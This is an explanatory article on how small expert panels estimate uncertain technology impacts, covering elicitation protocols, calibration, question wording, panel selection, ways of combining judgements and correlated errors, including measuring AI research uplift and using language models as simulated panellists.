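# Expert elicitation for estimating technology impacts: how small panels of senior researchers are used and how reliable their judgements are

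## What expert elicitation is and why small panels are used

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgements about an uncertain quantity, usually as probabilities or ranges. Governments and companies use it when they need a number that nobody can yet measure. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a 2014 talk, the engineer Granger Morgan describes studies he took part in where experts estimated how far the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, how likely the Atlantic's overturning circulation is to collapse, and what a small nuclear reactor would cost. The panel of experts is often small, roughly 5 to 20 people.

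A common question about a new technology is how much it speeds up research. AI companies now ask their own staff this about AI, and sometimes they ask very few of them. Anthropic reported staff surveys in its system cards for the models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 (a system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities and risks). Those surveys had fewer than 20 respondents, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. How much to trust such answers depends on how the organisers asked the question and how well similar experts have judged in the past.

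### Subjective probability, quantiles and calibration

Elicitation relies on subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person believes something, given all their evidence. Frank Ramsey set out the idea in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed it. It lets an expert assign a probability to an event that will happen at most once. These probabilities still have to obey the laws of probability, and they should converge on the observed frequencies when there is plenty of data on repeated events.

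Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities. Morgan describes an exercise in which members of a committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board gave the probabilities they attached to such words. The lowest probability that members counted as "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude.

Morgan illustrates elicitation by asking a colleague who has often driven to the airport in the middle of the day how long the next such drive will take. Morgan first asks for the longest time the colleague could expect, and the colleague says 45 minutes. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague recalls a 60-minute drive that led to a missed flight and raises the maximum to 65. For the minimum, the colleague assumes 30 miles at about 60 miles an hour and settles on 25 to 30 minutes. The colleague then gives a 98% probability that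 the drive will take less than 60 minutes and a 65% probability that it will take more than 40. Morgan asks for a best estimate only at the end, because people who begin with a single number tend to stay too close to it.

These answers trace a curve. A quantile is a value that, in the expert's opinion, the true answer has a stated chance of falling below. So 60 minutes is the colleague's 98% quantile and 40 minutes is the 35% quantile. Many studies ask only for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The 50% quantile is the median, and the true answer is equally likely to fall above or below it. The range between the other two should contain the true answer nine times in ten.

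A hundred drives would be enough to show whether the colleague estimates travel times well, though one would not. If the colleague gives a 90% range before each drive and about 90 of the actual times fall inside, the colleague is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often things turn out as stated. If only 60 fall inside, the ranges were too narrow, which researchers call overconfidence. Fewer trials give weaker evidence. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, considers an expert who gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities. Three or four misses could be bad luck, but ten would be hard to explain that way.

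Organisers also look at informativeness, which is how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with some background range, because calibration alone is not enough. A colleague who always said the trip to the airport takes "between ten minutes and five hours" would almost never be wrong, but that range is too wide to help anyone decide when to leave.

Studies usually find that people are overconfident in their estimates. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), the statistician Anthony O'Hagan writes that when people in studies gave 95% ranges, perhaps as few as 65% of the ranges contained the truth. Researchers may cause some of this by choosing test questions with surprising answers, but O'Hagan also suspects that people cannot tell 95% from 99%. He asked participants on a training course about a taxi journey to Heathrow that a map service put at 33 minutes. One group first gave an upper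 limit they were 95% sure of, and the other first gave a limit they were "almost sure" of. Both groups' limits averaged about 90 minutes, though this was a single small sample. Physicists have also been overconfident about their own measurements. Morgan notes that for over two decades the stated uncertainty range around the recommended value for the speed of light excluded the best value known today.

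### Surveys, committees and tournaments

An opinion survey describes a population, so it matters who was in the sample and how many replied. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about their use of AI, and warned of selection bias because only about 2% of the people it emailed had responded. By contrast, Morgan uses a panel to capture the range of responsible judgement in a field, and so picks people who between them hold all the major views. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) similarly commits its staff to representing the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views. So if eight members of a panel of ten agree, this does not show that 80% of the field does.

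A committee usually works towards a statement that all its members can sign, which can hide the disagreement that a decision-maker most needs to see. Junior members also defer to senior ones, a forceful speaker can sway the group, and O'Hagan warns that seeking consensus tends to make the result overconfident. In most elicitations, each expert states probabilities separately and the disagreement stays on the record. SHELF, one of the established protocols, is closer to a committee because its experts discuss their views and settle on a group answer. That answer is still a probability distribution, which shows how unsure they are.

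In a forecasting tournament, people compete on many questions that events will soon settle. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes one run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, on matters such as changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. To win, a team had to move its probabilities fastest towards 1 for things that happened and 0 for things that did not, while avoiding the steep penalties for confident mistakes. Counted day by day, the winning team's best methods for combining its members' forecasts favoured the correct outcome 86.2% of the time. A panel that estimates what a technology will do over ten years gets no such feedback. Some organisers therefore score the experts on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn.

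Panels are small partly because the work is slow. Aspinall estimates that each expert needs between a few hours and a week, and that the total labour is between one month and one year of one person's time. On many technical questions, few people know enough to help. Larger panels also add little accuracy. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, conclude from earlier simulations and experiments that 5 to 12 people are enough for a fairly robust average when every expert has the same weight. With fewer than five, one odd answer can move the result, and each person added beyond 12 contributes very little. *Predicting Experimental Results*, by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, found that averaging five academics' forecasts of experimental results brought a large gain in accuracy over individual forecasts. Averaging removes errors that people make independently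 of one another, but adding members does not help if they share the panel's mistaken assumption.

### When to use it

Elicitation is easy to do cheaply and badly, and Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) argues that it is sensible only under three conditions: a decision is due before scientists could finish the research that would settle the matter, existing data and models fall short of what the decision requires, and there are people whose knowledge gives them a basis for prediction.

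The condition about predictive knowledge is probably the easiest to overlook, since people can know a great deal about a subject and still be unable to forecast it. Morgan thinks doubt about experts' ability to predict should grow as questions move away from natural science and well-validated models, and towards outcomes that depend on how individuals and societies behave. A tool's effect on research depends partly on what the tool can do, which is largely a technical question, and partly on behaviour, including what researchers choose to work on once they have it and how their organisations change around it. A senior researcher may be an excellent judge of the technical question but no better than anyone else at predicting the behaviour.

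Morgan also warns against treating elicitation as a low-cost alternative to doing the science. Hanea and colleagues likewise would use experts only where other data are insufficient or inappropriate and there is little chance of getting more. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) describes the result as a temporary summary of limited knowledge, which policymakers can use until further research is done. On that view, an organisation that convenes a panel every year without ever funding that research is misusing the method.

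### Origins

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed Delphi, one of the first formal elicitation methods, in the 1950s and 1960s, and used it for a well-known set of technology forecasts in 1964. Early Delphi studies collected single best guesses, which don't show how uncertain the experts were. Nuclear safety analysts needed to know that uncertainty, because severe reactor accidents are too rare to assess from statistics alone, and expert elicitation became an essential part of risk assessments at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

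Volcanologists adopted expert elicitation after a public failure. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated a large population for months ahead of an eruption that never fully developed, while the scientists quarrelled in public. Aspinall and a colleague, Gordon Woo, later proposed a formal elicitation procedure for the next crisis. When the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active in July 1995 after 400 years of quiet, the scientists there were the first to use such a procedure in a volcanic emergency. More than seventy scientists and support staff worked on the monitoring over the following decade, and nearly all of them took part in elicitations. The method remained a key aid to decisions throughout the eruption, which Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) date from 1995 to 2018.

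### Research productivity and the missing comparison

Research productivity is research output or progress per unit of research effort. Economists have a more exact version. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define it as

research productivity = (growth rate of output) ÷ (effective number of researchers)

For the whole economy, "output" means total factor productivity, the part of economic output that more labour and capital do not explain. Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives how many the money could have hired. Research productivity is the growth rate of output divided by this number, so it is constant only if the same number of researchers keeps producing the same percentage improvement every year.

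By this measure, research productivity has been falling. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, growth of 35% a year, but the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 6.8% a year. Across the US economy, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

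That decline makes the effect of any new tool hard to see. If a tool added about 7% a year to research productivity in chips, measured productivity would stay flat, and an observer might conclude that the tool did nothing. Seeing its effect would require watching the same laboratory over the same months without the tool, which is impossible.

A randomised trial, which assigns the tool to people or tasks by chance, comes closest. But trials usually cover individual tasks rather than whole fields, and for AI it is getting harder to fill the no-tool group. METR (2026) saw more selection in which developers and tasks entered its second trial of AI coding tools. It attributes this mainly to developers expecting more from AI, though lower pay probably contributed ($50 an hour, down from $150). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also mentions that many developers run several AI agents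 at once. This complicates any measure based on time per task.

### Speed, value and progress

A tool's effect is usually called uplift, the factor by which it raises a person's or team's output. That factor depends on what one counts as output, and even a perfect comparison would not settle what to count.

METR (2026), in a note on how people switch between tasks, gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Each takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

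The old day's work took eight hours and would now take six, so those tasks go 33% faster. The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, so those tasks go 50% faster. Both figures are correct measures of speed, but for different sets of tasks.

How much more valuable the work is depends on what the extra pull requests are worth. METR supposes that value is the square root of documents times pull requests, so producing more of one without the other brings diminishing returns. Value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, or 41%. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value always lies between the speedup on the old tasks and the speedup on the new ones, but these can be far apart. If a pull request took five hours before AI and one hour after, the old tasks would go 67% faster and the new ones 200% faster, with value up 124%.

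How much faster the field advances also depends on things the tool does not speed up. A twelve-month research project might involve six months of people's work and six months of waiting for experiments to run. If everyone on the project gains the same 41% in value, the work shrinks to about 4.2 months, the waiting stays at six, and the project takes 10.2 months. If every project in the field were like this one, the field would move about 17% faster, even though the tool makes the engineer's new tasks go 50% faster.

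Respondents to METR's survey also reported larger gains in speed than in value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One reason may be that people take on work of little value because AI makes it quick. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer, even if the project hardly needs it. METR's impression is that respondents commonly think in terms of speed, even though survey designers usually care about value. If a question uses only the word "productivity", one panellist may answer about speed and another about the pace of the field, and the average of their answers will not measure either.

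## How a panel is chosen and questioned

Suppose a research funder wants to know how much new software will shorten projects in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It can't wait for a trial, so it invites ten senior biologists to estimate the time saved. Organisers of real panels like this usually follow one of a few established protocols. Four common ones are Delphi, SHELF, IDEA and the classical model, which differ mostly in how they handle disagreement among the experts.

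### Writing the question

The funder's first draft of the question is "How much will the software speed up structural biology over the next few years?" One biologist might estimate the hours saved at a computer, another the months saved on a project, and another the extra structures the whole field will publish.

Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, distinguish uncertainty, which observation removes, from ambiguity, which people remove by agreeing what words mean. If the ten biologists are answering different questions, part of the spread in their answers is ambiguity, and no later observation could show who was right. The remedy is to ask about something that a person could in principle observe. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, advise stating the time, the place, the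 units and the method of measurement. A repaired question might read:

> Suppose 100 projects start in European university laboratories in 2027, each to determine the structure of one human membrane protein by electron microscopy. A lottery gives 50 of them the software on the first day, and the other 50 may use anything else on the market. Each project's time is the number of months from the first day until the team deposits a finished structure in a public database, and unfinished projects count as the slowest. By what percentage will the median time be shorter in the group with the software?

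Somebody could run this trial, though nobody has to, and the result would settle the question. Some ambiguity remains, such as what counts as a finished structure. Cooke and Goossens accept that some ambiguity will always remain, and would stop trying to remove it when doing so is no longer worth the effort. Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, check the draft.

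It also helps to ask experts only for what the data cannot supply. In 2014 O'Hagan ran a panel for a British government project estimating the number of long-term illnesses among people aged 85 and over in 2035. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* recounts that good figures already existed for the current rate of illness and the future population, so the panel judged only the percentage change in the rate. The organisers then multiplied the three together. This works if learning one of the quantities would not change the experts' beliefs about the others.

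The funder could do something similar. If laboratory records show that analysing images takes three months of a typical twelve-month project, and the software affects only that step, the biologists need to judge only how much it will shorten the analysis. Even instant analysis would shorten the project by only 25%.

### Choosing the biologists

Reputation seems to be a poor guide to who gives good estimates, though the funder will be tempted to invite the most eminent people it can find. Aspinall's 2013 lecture *Expert Elicitation* describes a panel of reservoir engineers who rated one another. The resulting ranking differed greatly from their ranking on test questions. Hanea and colleagues likewise cite research that found no correlation between credentials or peer recommendation and the quality of people's judgements about uncertain facts.

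Hemming and colleagues select experts mainly on whether they can understand the questions. They also look for variety in age, gender, background and specialism, hoping that people who differ in these ways will also think differently. By that standard, ten senior biologists are a rather narrow panel. Heads of laboratories may know the field's history well, but the people who run the microscopes may know better what takes up the time.

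SHELF organisers also consider temperament, because their experts have to talk to one another. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* advises against inviting anyone who would defer to another member, such as that member's former student. It may be better for a very eminent person with immovable opinions to send a written judgement for the others to consider.

The organisers should record conflicts of interest before the elicitation. SHELF has a form for this, which also lists each participant's expertise and training. A biologist who owns shares in the software company has an obvious conflict, and the funder may prefer to invite someone else. Subtler biases are harder to exclude. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) warns that people overestimate the chance of outcomes they want even when they have no declared interest. For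 example, a biologist who has just spent a grant on the software may badly want it to work.

Hanea and colleagues give the current practical advice for SHELF, IDEA and the classical model as 4 to 10 experts, plus a few extra in case some drop out. The lower limit is based on the studies of averaging described earlier, and the upper limit is based more on the practicalities of running a meeting. O'Hagan prefers 4 to 8 for SHELF because more people usually prolong the discussion without adding much knowledge. Hemming and colleagues aim for 10 to 20, even though the evidence they cite shows only minor gains beyond 6 to 12. The classical model has no theoretical maximum, since its experts don't need to debate their answers. Ten biologists are therefore enough for any of the protocols, and close to the most that one facilitator can manage in a discussion.

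### Evidence and training

Before a SHELF workshop, the organisers compile an evidence dossier. The experts read a draft, add anything missing, and refer to the dossier when they explain their answers. The dossier is meant to counter the availability heuristic, people's tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, which is often something recent or their own work. For the biologists, it might contain tests of the software, the lengths of past projects, and what happened when laboratories adopted earlier tools.

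Hemming and colleagues would withhold such material until the experts have made their first estimates. They worry about anchoring, in which a person starts from a number they have seen and adjusts too little. If the dossier repeats a developer's claim that projects go 60% faster, that figure could raise all ten estimates. But without any dossier, each biologist may generalise from the last project in their own laboratory. The funder could compromise by supplying records of past projects at the start and the developer's claims after the first round.

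The biologists also need practice in stating probabilities, since few will have done it formally. Practice questions can be about the weather or share prices, because the outcomes are soon known. When the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) first tried a version of Delphi that collects probabilities, it emailed the experts detailed instructions. According to *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, their answers showed that they had either not read the instructions or not fully understood them, and this failure led to an online course. It is less clear whether training makes people better judges or only better at filling in the form. Hanea and colleagues found no formal study showing that it improves judgement in structured protocols, apart from some work on undergraduates.

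### Asking for the numbers

In all four protocols, the experts make their first estimates privately. A SHELF facilitator first asks each biologist for a lower and an upper limit, and the biologist should be very surprised if the true value fell outside them. The facilitator then asks the biologist to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside one of the limits. If the biologist would find the report believable, rather than assume it was mistaken, the range is too narrow.

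Suppose one biologist settles on limits of −5% and 50%. The lower limit is negative because teams might lose time learning the software. The facilitator next asks for the median, which the biologist puts at 15%, and then for the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. The biologist chooses 8% and 24%, and so thinks the answer is equally likely to fall below 8%, between 8% and 15%, between 15% and 24%, or above 24%.

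As in Morgan's airport example, experts give the extremes first so that an early best guess cannot act as an anchor. This order also means that nobody else has to suggest a figure. O'Hagan tested the effect of suggested figures on about 180 people who took his courses. He asked them for the probability that the 2011 census counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it counted more than 2 million. Some people answered the 8 million question first, and others the 2 million question. Those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. Experts who set their own limits still have two anchors, but these lie on either side of the median, and O'Hagan expects their effects to roughly cancel out.

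Ready-made ranges can also distort answers, because people tend to spread their probability across the categories they see. O'Hagan asked another group how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. People gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7% when it was one category, and a total of 10.4% when he split it into two categories. The sample was small, but the result agrees with older experiments. The funder might push the biologists' answers upwards by offering them five categories for large effects and one for small effects.

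IDEA organisers often use four steps: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure the expert is that the truth lies within the range. The expert picks the level of confidence, usually between 50% and 100%, and the analyst then stretches or shrinks everyone's range to a common level, such as 80%:

new lower limit = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 80 ÷ stated confidence

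new upper limit = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 80 ÷ stated confidence

If a biologist gives a range of 0% to 40%, with a best guess of 15% and 60% confidence, converting it to 80% confidence gives a range of −5% to about 48%. Hemming and colleagues use this rule because it is easy to explain, and they invite experts to correct the new range if it does not match what they believe. An earlier experiment found less overconfidence when people chose their own level of confidence and their ranges were then converted.

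Organisers of classical-model panels usually ask experts directly for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. O'Hagan prefers quartiles because he doubts that people can tell 95% from 99%.

### What to do when they disagree

The ten biologists' medians might run from 5% to 40%. In a Delphi study, a facilitator collects their estimates and reasons and sends everyone an anonymous summary. Each biologist then revises their estimate alone, and the cycle can repeat. Anonymity is meant to stop people deferring to a famous colleague or giving in to a forceful speaker. However, a biologist who spots a mistake in someone's reasoning cannot question that person directly.

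Traditional Delphi studies continue until the group reaches consensus, but consensus has no agreed definition. Soares and colleagues report thresholds from 51% to 80% agreement. Answers can also converge because people move towards the average without learning anything. EFSA's version does not need a definition of consensus because it fixes the number of rounds and then combines the answers mathematically.

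In SHELF, by contrast, the facilitator reveals all the private judgements and asks the biologists to explain their differences. Those who said 40% might know of a pilot study, while those who said 5% might point out that every team still has to queue for a microscope. SHELF's developers think averaging the original answers would waste this knowledge. They also recognise that a discussion will not make ten people believe the same thing, so the facilitator asks the group to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. O'Hagan writes that in his experience experts have never failed to agree on this.

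The facilitator can discourage haggling over the median by changing the type of question at this stage, for example by asking what probability the observer would give to a shortening of more than 30%. The facilitator also watches for groupthink, which may have occurred if the group ends up more certain than its members' first answers justify. In the 2014 health panel, the group gave a 20% probability to the rate of illness rising by more than 4%, although only one expert had privately put that probability below 25%. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* says that the experts had reasons for the lower figure, but that the written record omitted those reasons, so a reader could fairly doubt the result.

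All this demands a lot of the facilitator. O'Hagan wants someone with experience of SHELF, but the SHELF website suggests that an untrained person who follows the documentation carefully should manage competently.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The biologists would make private estimates, discuss them with a facilitator, and then make a second set of private estimates, which the analyst combines. The discussion is meant to let people share evidence and clear up misunderstandings without pressure to agree. Hemming and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The average in the first round was 10.16, because one person gave a very high figure while everyone else's best guess was 0.5 or lower. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average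 fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. One example chosen by the protocol's developers is weak evidence that IDEA works in general.

A second round helps only if people complete it. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe a project at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in which computer scientists judged whether AI could answer questions from tests designed for humans. After a three-hour online meeting, the organisers invited them to revise their survey answers. None did, although they had often said during the meeting how they would change them. The funder would do better to collect the biologists' second estimates before the meeting ends.

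In the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed, experts answer separately, do not see one another's estimates, and are not asked to reach a consensus. They also answer seed questions, and their scores on these can determine how much weight each person's judgement receives, using formulas explained in the next section. This is meant to prevent eminence or eloquence from deciding whose opinion counts. Aspinall argues that forced agreement cannot be a valid scientific goal. The experts agree on the method for combining their answers before they know the outcome, but they do not have to adopt the result as a personal belief.

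Good seed questions resemble the question the panel has to answer. Soares and colleagues describe a panel that forecast rates of antibiotic resistance in bacteria and answered ten seed questions about the same rates in earlier years. The funder could ask how long recent projects took at a facility whose records are unpublished, but no such records exist for software that laboratories have not used yet. The seed questions would therefore show who understands ordinary projects and states uncertainty well, and the funder would have to assume that the same people are good at judging the effect of the new software.

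None of these protocols has a proven overall advantage. Hanea and colleagues knew of no large experiment comparing SHELF, IDEA and the classical model, and the evidence from panels asked questions with known answers, which a later section covers, is mostly about how to combine judgements. Baret and colleagues recommend discussion for small, mixed groups with complex questions, and mathematical combination when there are many experts or many questions. For ten biologists and one difficult question, IDEA seems a sensible choice, perhaps with some seed questions. If several of the biologists depend on another member for funding, Delphi's anonymity might matter more.

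### Keeping a record

The funder should publish the exact question, the panel's membership and interests, the evidence, both rounds of estimates and the reasons for them. Readers do not need to know who said what. SHELF's forms name the participants but keep the discussion anonymous. FSANZ, the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand, describes classical-model panels in which no public document links an expert's name to an answer (2024). Hemming and colleagues advise showing each expert's final estimate next to the combined one, so readers can see how far the experts still disagree.

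Organisers often record little about their method. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service. Twenty-three relied on some form of expert judgement, but only four gave specific details of the method.

### Language models on the panel

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, therefore tried replacing the experts with large language models. They gave copies of one model five different personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Another copy acted as mediator and summarised the answers between rounds.

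To test accuracy, they hid an AI agent's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks and asked the personas, in a single round, to estimate it from the other agents' results. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The other agents' average would have been off by 12 to 20 points. The panels did well, but the task was mostly to estimate one missing value in a table of results. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see, which is closer to the situation of judging a new research tool.

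The models were worse at expressing uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated intervals. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tested models' estimates of population statistics, each given with a 95% range. Larger models were more accurate, but more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy or calibration. Web search helped some models modestly but made the already accurate ones worse.

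Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panels with human ones. In a study of how much AI would help people to create malware, two human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 points, while the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by only 5. The match was poorer for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise. For 2050 under high warming, both models gave medians of about 65 millimetres, against 120 for the human experts, and nobody yet knows which is closer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that groups of human experts disagree so much about AI risk that they are an uncertain standard for judging the models. The workshop's participants considered human specialists the most valid source, though a scarce one.

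A panel of personas is also less varied than it looks. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's tests, different personas on the same model gave first answers that differed by 2.4 points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, these gaps fell to 0.5 and 4.4. Adding personas is therefore a bit like asking the same expert again. This is a problem for *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which describes a Delphi panel of 50 copies of the small model GPT-4o-mini. The copies whose answers varied least between rounds received the most weight, but a copy can be consistent and wrong. The paper suggests mixing models with human experts. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had one model play five experts on Germany's energy transition and told them to argue and not to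 agree too quickly. Outsiders can inspect every step in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words, but the same model wrote all sides of the argument. Ross and Ross present the work as a proof of concept.

Other researchers keep the human panel and use AI as an assistant. In *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), the AI prepares material for a small panel of senior specialists, using sources approved by a human expert. One of the paper's tests checked whether a model could reproduce the conclusions of six published expert consensus documents using only the public evidence available at the time. This is a reasonable test of an assistant that summarises evidence, but not much of a test of forecasting.

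A model panel may be most useful to the funder as a cheap way to test its question about the software before taking up the biologists' time. One of the human studies that Lorenz and Fritz repeated asked about ransomware, and its briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The question was about the size of the payment, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The misunderstanding was clear from their written reasoning. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. The funder should not show the models' estimates to the biologists until they have written down their own, because those numbers could become anchors too.

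## How judgements are combined, and what a small panel can deliver

Suppose five of the funder's biologists estimate how many times faster a project will go with the new software, and their answers are 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 10. The mean is 3.2, which is higher than four of the five answers. The median, or middle answer, is 1.5. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is about 2.2. The funder could therefore report that the software roughly triples the pace of a project or that it raises it by half, depending on whether it uses the mean or the median.

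Most of the gap comes from the biologist who said 10. Had that answer been 20, the mean would be 5.2, the geometric mean 2.5, and the median still 1.5. The mean also depends on whether the organisers ask about speed or time. A project that goes twice as fast takes 50% of the old time, so the five answers become 83%, 77%, 67%, 50% and 10% of the old time. Those average 57%, which is a speed-up of only 1.7. The geometric mean and the median give the same speed-up either way, which makes them safer summaries of ratios. The mean is still useful if the funder thinks each of the five answers is equally likely to be right, because 3.2 is then the expected number of projects a team will finish in the time it now takes to finish one.

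### Averaging whole distributions

Quantiles, like single numbers, can be combined in several ways. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives an example in which two experts estimate a percentage. One gives 5, 15 and 25 as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, and the other gives 40, 50 and 60. These could be two biologists' estimates of how much shorter projects will be.

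The simplest method is to average the quantiles, which gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5. The older method is to average, for every possible value, the experts' probabilities that the truth lies below it. This requires a complete curve for each expert, so Hanea and Nane spread the probability evenly between the quantiles and over the rest of the scale from 0 to 100. Averaging the two curves gives a median of about 35 and a 90% range from about 6 to 59.

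The two averaging methods differ most in the middle of the scale. Neither expert gives more than a 2% probability to a value between 25 and 40, and averaging their probabilities gives a figure below 2%. Averaging their quantiles gives about 67%, so that combined forecast places most of its probability on a range that both experts consider very unlikely.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains the difference in terms of variance, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For averaged probabilities,

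combined variance = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

Disagreement therefore makes the combined distribution wider. But when quantiles are averaged, the combined variance never exceeds the average of the experts' variances, no matter how far apart the experts are. The combined range is as wide as the experts' ranges are on average.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that both methods produce the same mean and that averaging quantiles always produces the narrower forecast. This is an advantage if the experts are well calibrated, because averaging their probabilities then tends to give ranges that are too wide. But experts are usually overconfident, and the extra width from averaging probabilities partly makes up for that. Cooke compared the methods on 49 panels, using questions with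 known answers. A standard statistical test at the 5% level would reject the averaged quantiles as inaccurate in 28 panels and the averaged probabilities in only 2.

Averaging only the experts' medians, as many surveys in effect do, also performed worse in Cooke's data. The typical error was 63% of the true value, compared with 43% for the median of the averaged probabilities. Cooke does recommend averaging quantiles to interpolate between two distributions. If an expert has judged how widely a pollutant spreads at 10 and 20 kilometres, averaging the probabilities to estimate the spread at 15 kilometres can give more uncertainty than at 20, which makes no sense.

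Analysts can also take the median of the experts' distributions. If a third biologist gives quantiles of 10, 20 and 35, those are the middle answers, so the biologist who expects a 50% reduction has no influence on the numbers. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* reports that the median is better calibrated than averaged probabilities when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. Few small panels of senior people are likely to meet both conditions.

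The geometric mean of probabilities gives more weight to whoever is most certain. If one biologist gives a 1% chance that projects will go five times as fast and another gives 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but the geometric mean is about 9%, after rescaling so that "yes" and "no" add up to 100%. If the first biologist had said 0%, the result would be 0% whatever anyone else believed. An advantage of the method is that, if everyone interprets a new piece of evidence in the same way, the result is the same whether they update before or after their views are combined. With ordinary averaging, the order can change the result.

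Probability theory does not settle which method of combining judgements to use. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, compares the choice to designing a bicycle, which must obey Newton's laws but cannot be derived from them. For a small panel whose members are probably overconfident, averaging their probabilities seems the safest default.

### Errors that experts share

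How much averaging improves accuracy depends on how similar the experts' errors are. Suppose there are n experts, and each gives the true value plus an error. Every error has the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum of the errors is n lots of σ², one for each expert, plus n(n − 1) lots of rσ², one for each ordered pair of experts. The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n²:

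variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] ÷ n² = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

As the panel grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r does not change. If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/n, so n correlated experts reduce the variance as much as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.3, 8 experts are equivalent to about 2.6 independent experts, and 16 to about 2.9. However large the panel, the equivalent number never exceeds 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

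If one biologist's estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of 8 estimates is typically off by 6.2 points, the average of 16 by 5.9, and the average of a thousand by 5.5. If the biologists' errors were independent, the average of 8 would typically be off by 3.5 points. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind and called them "remarkably low".

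Correlations of this size do occur. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the truth on questions with known answers. Among eight experts on how material released in a nuclear accident disperses, the average correlation was about 0.55. On 10 of the 23 questions, all eight medians were on the same side of the truth. Eight independent coin tosses would all match about once in 128 tries. Among five investment managers forecasting office rents in Dutch cities, the average correlation was 0.32.

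This measure is crude because it ignores how far off each expert was. Taken as a rough guide, a correlation of 0.55 would make the eight dispersion experts worth fewer than two independent ones. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in about half of their panels. Those tended to be the panels with the most questions, so some of the others may also have had correlated errors but too few questions for the test to detect them.

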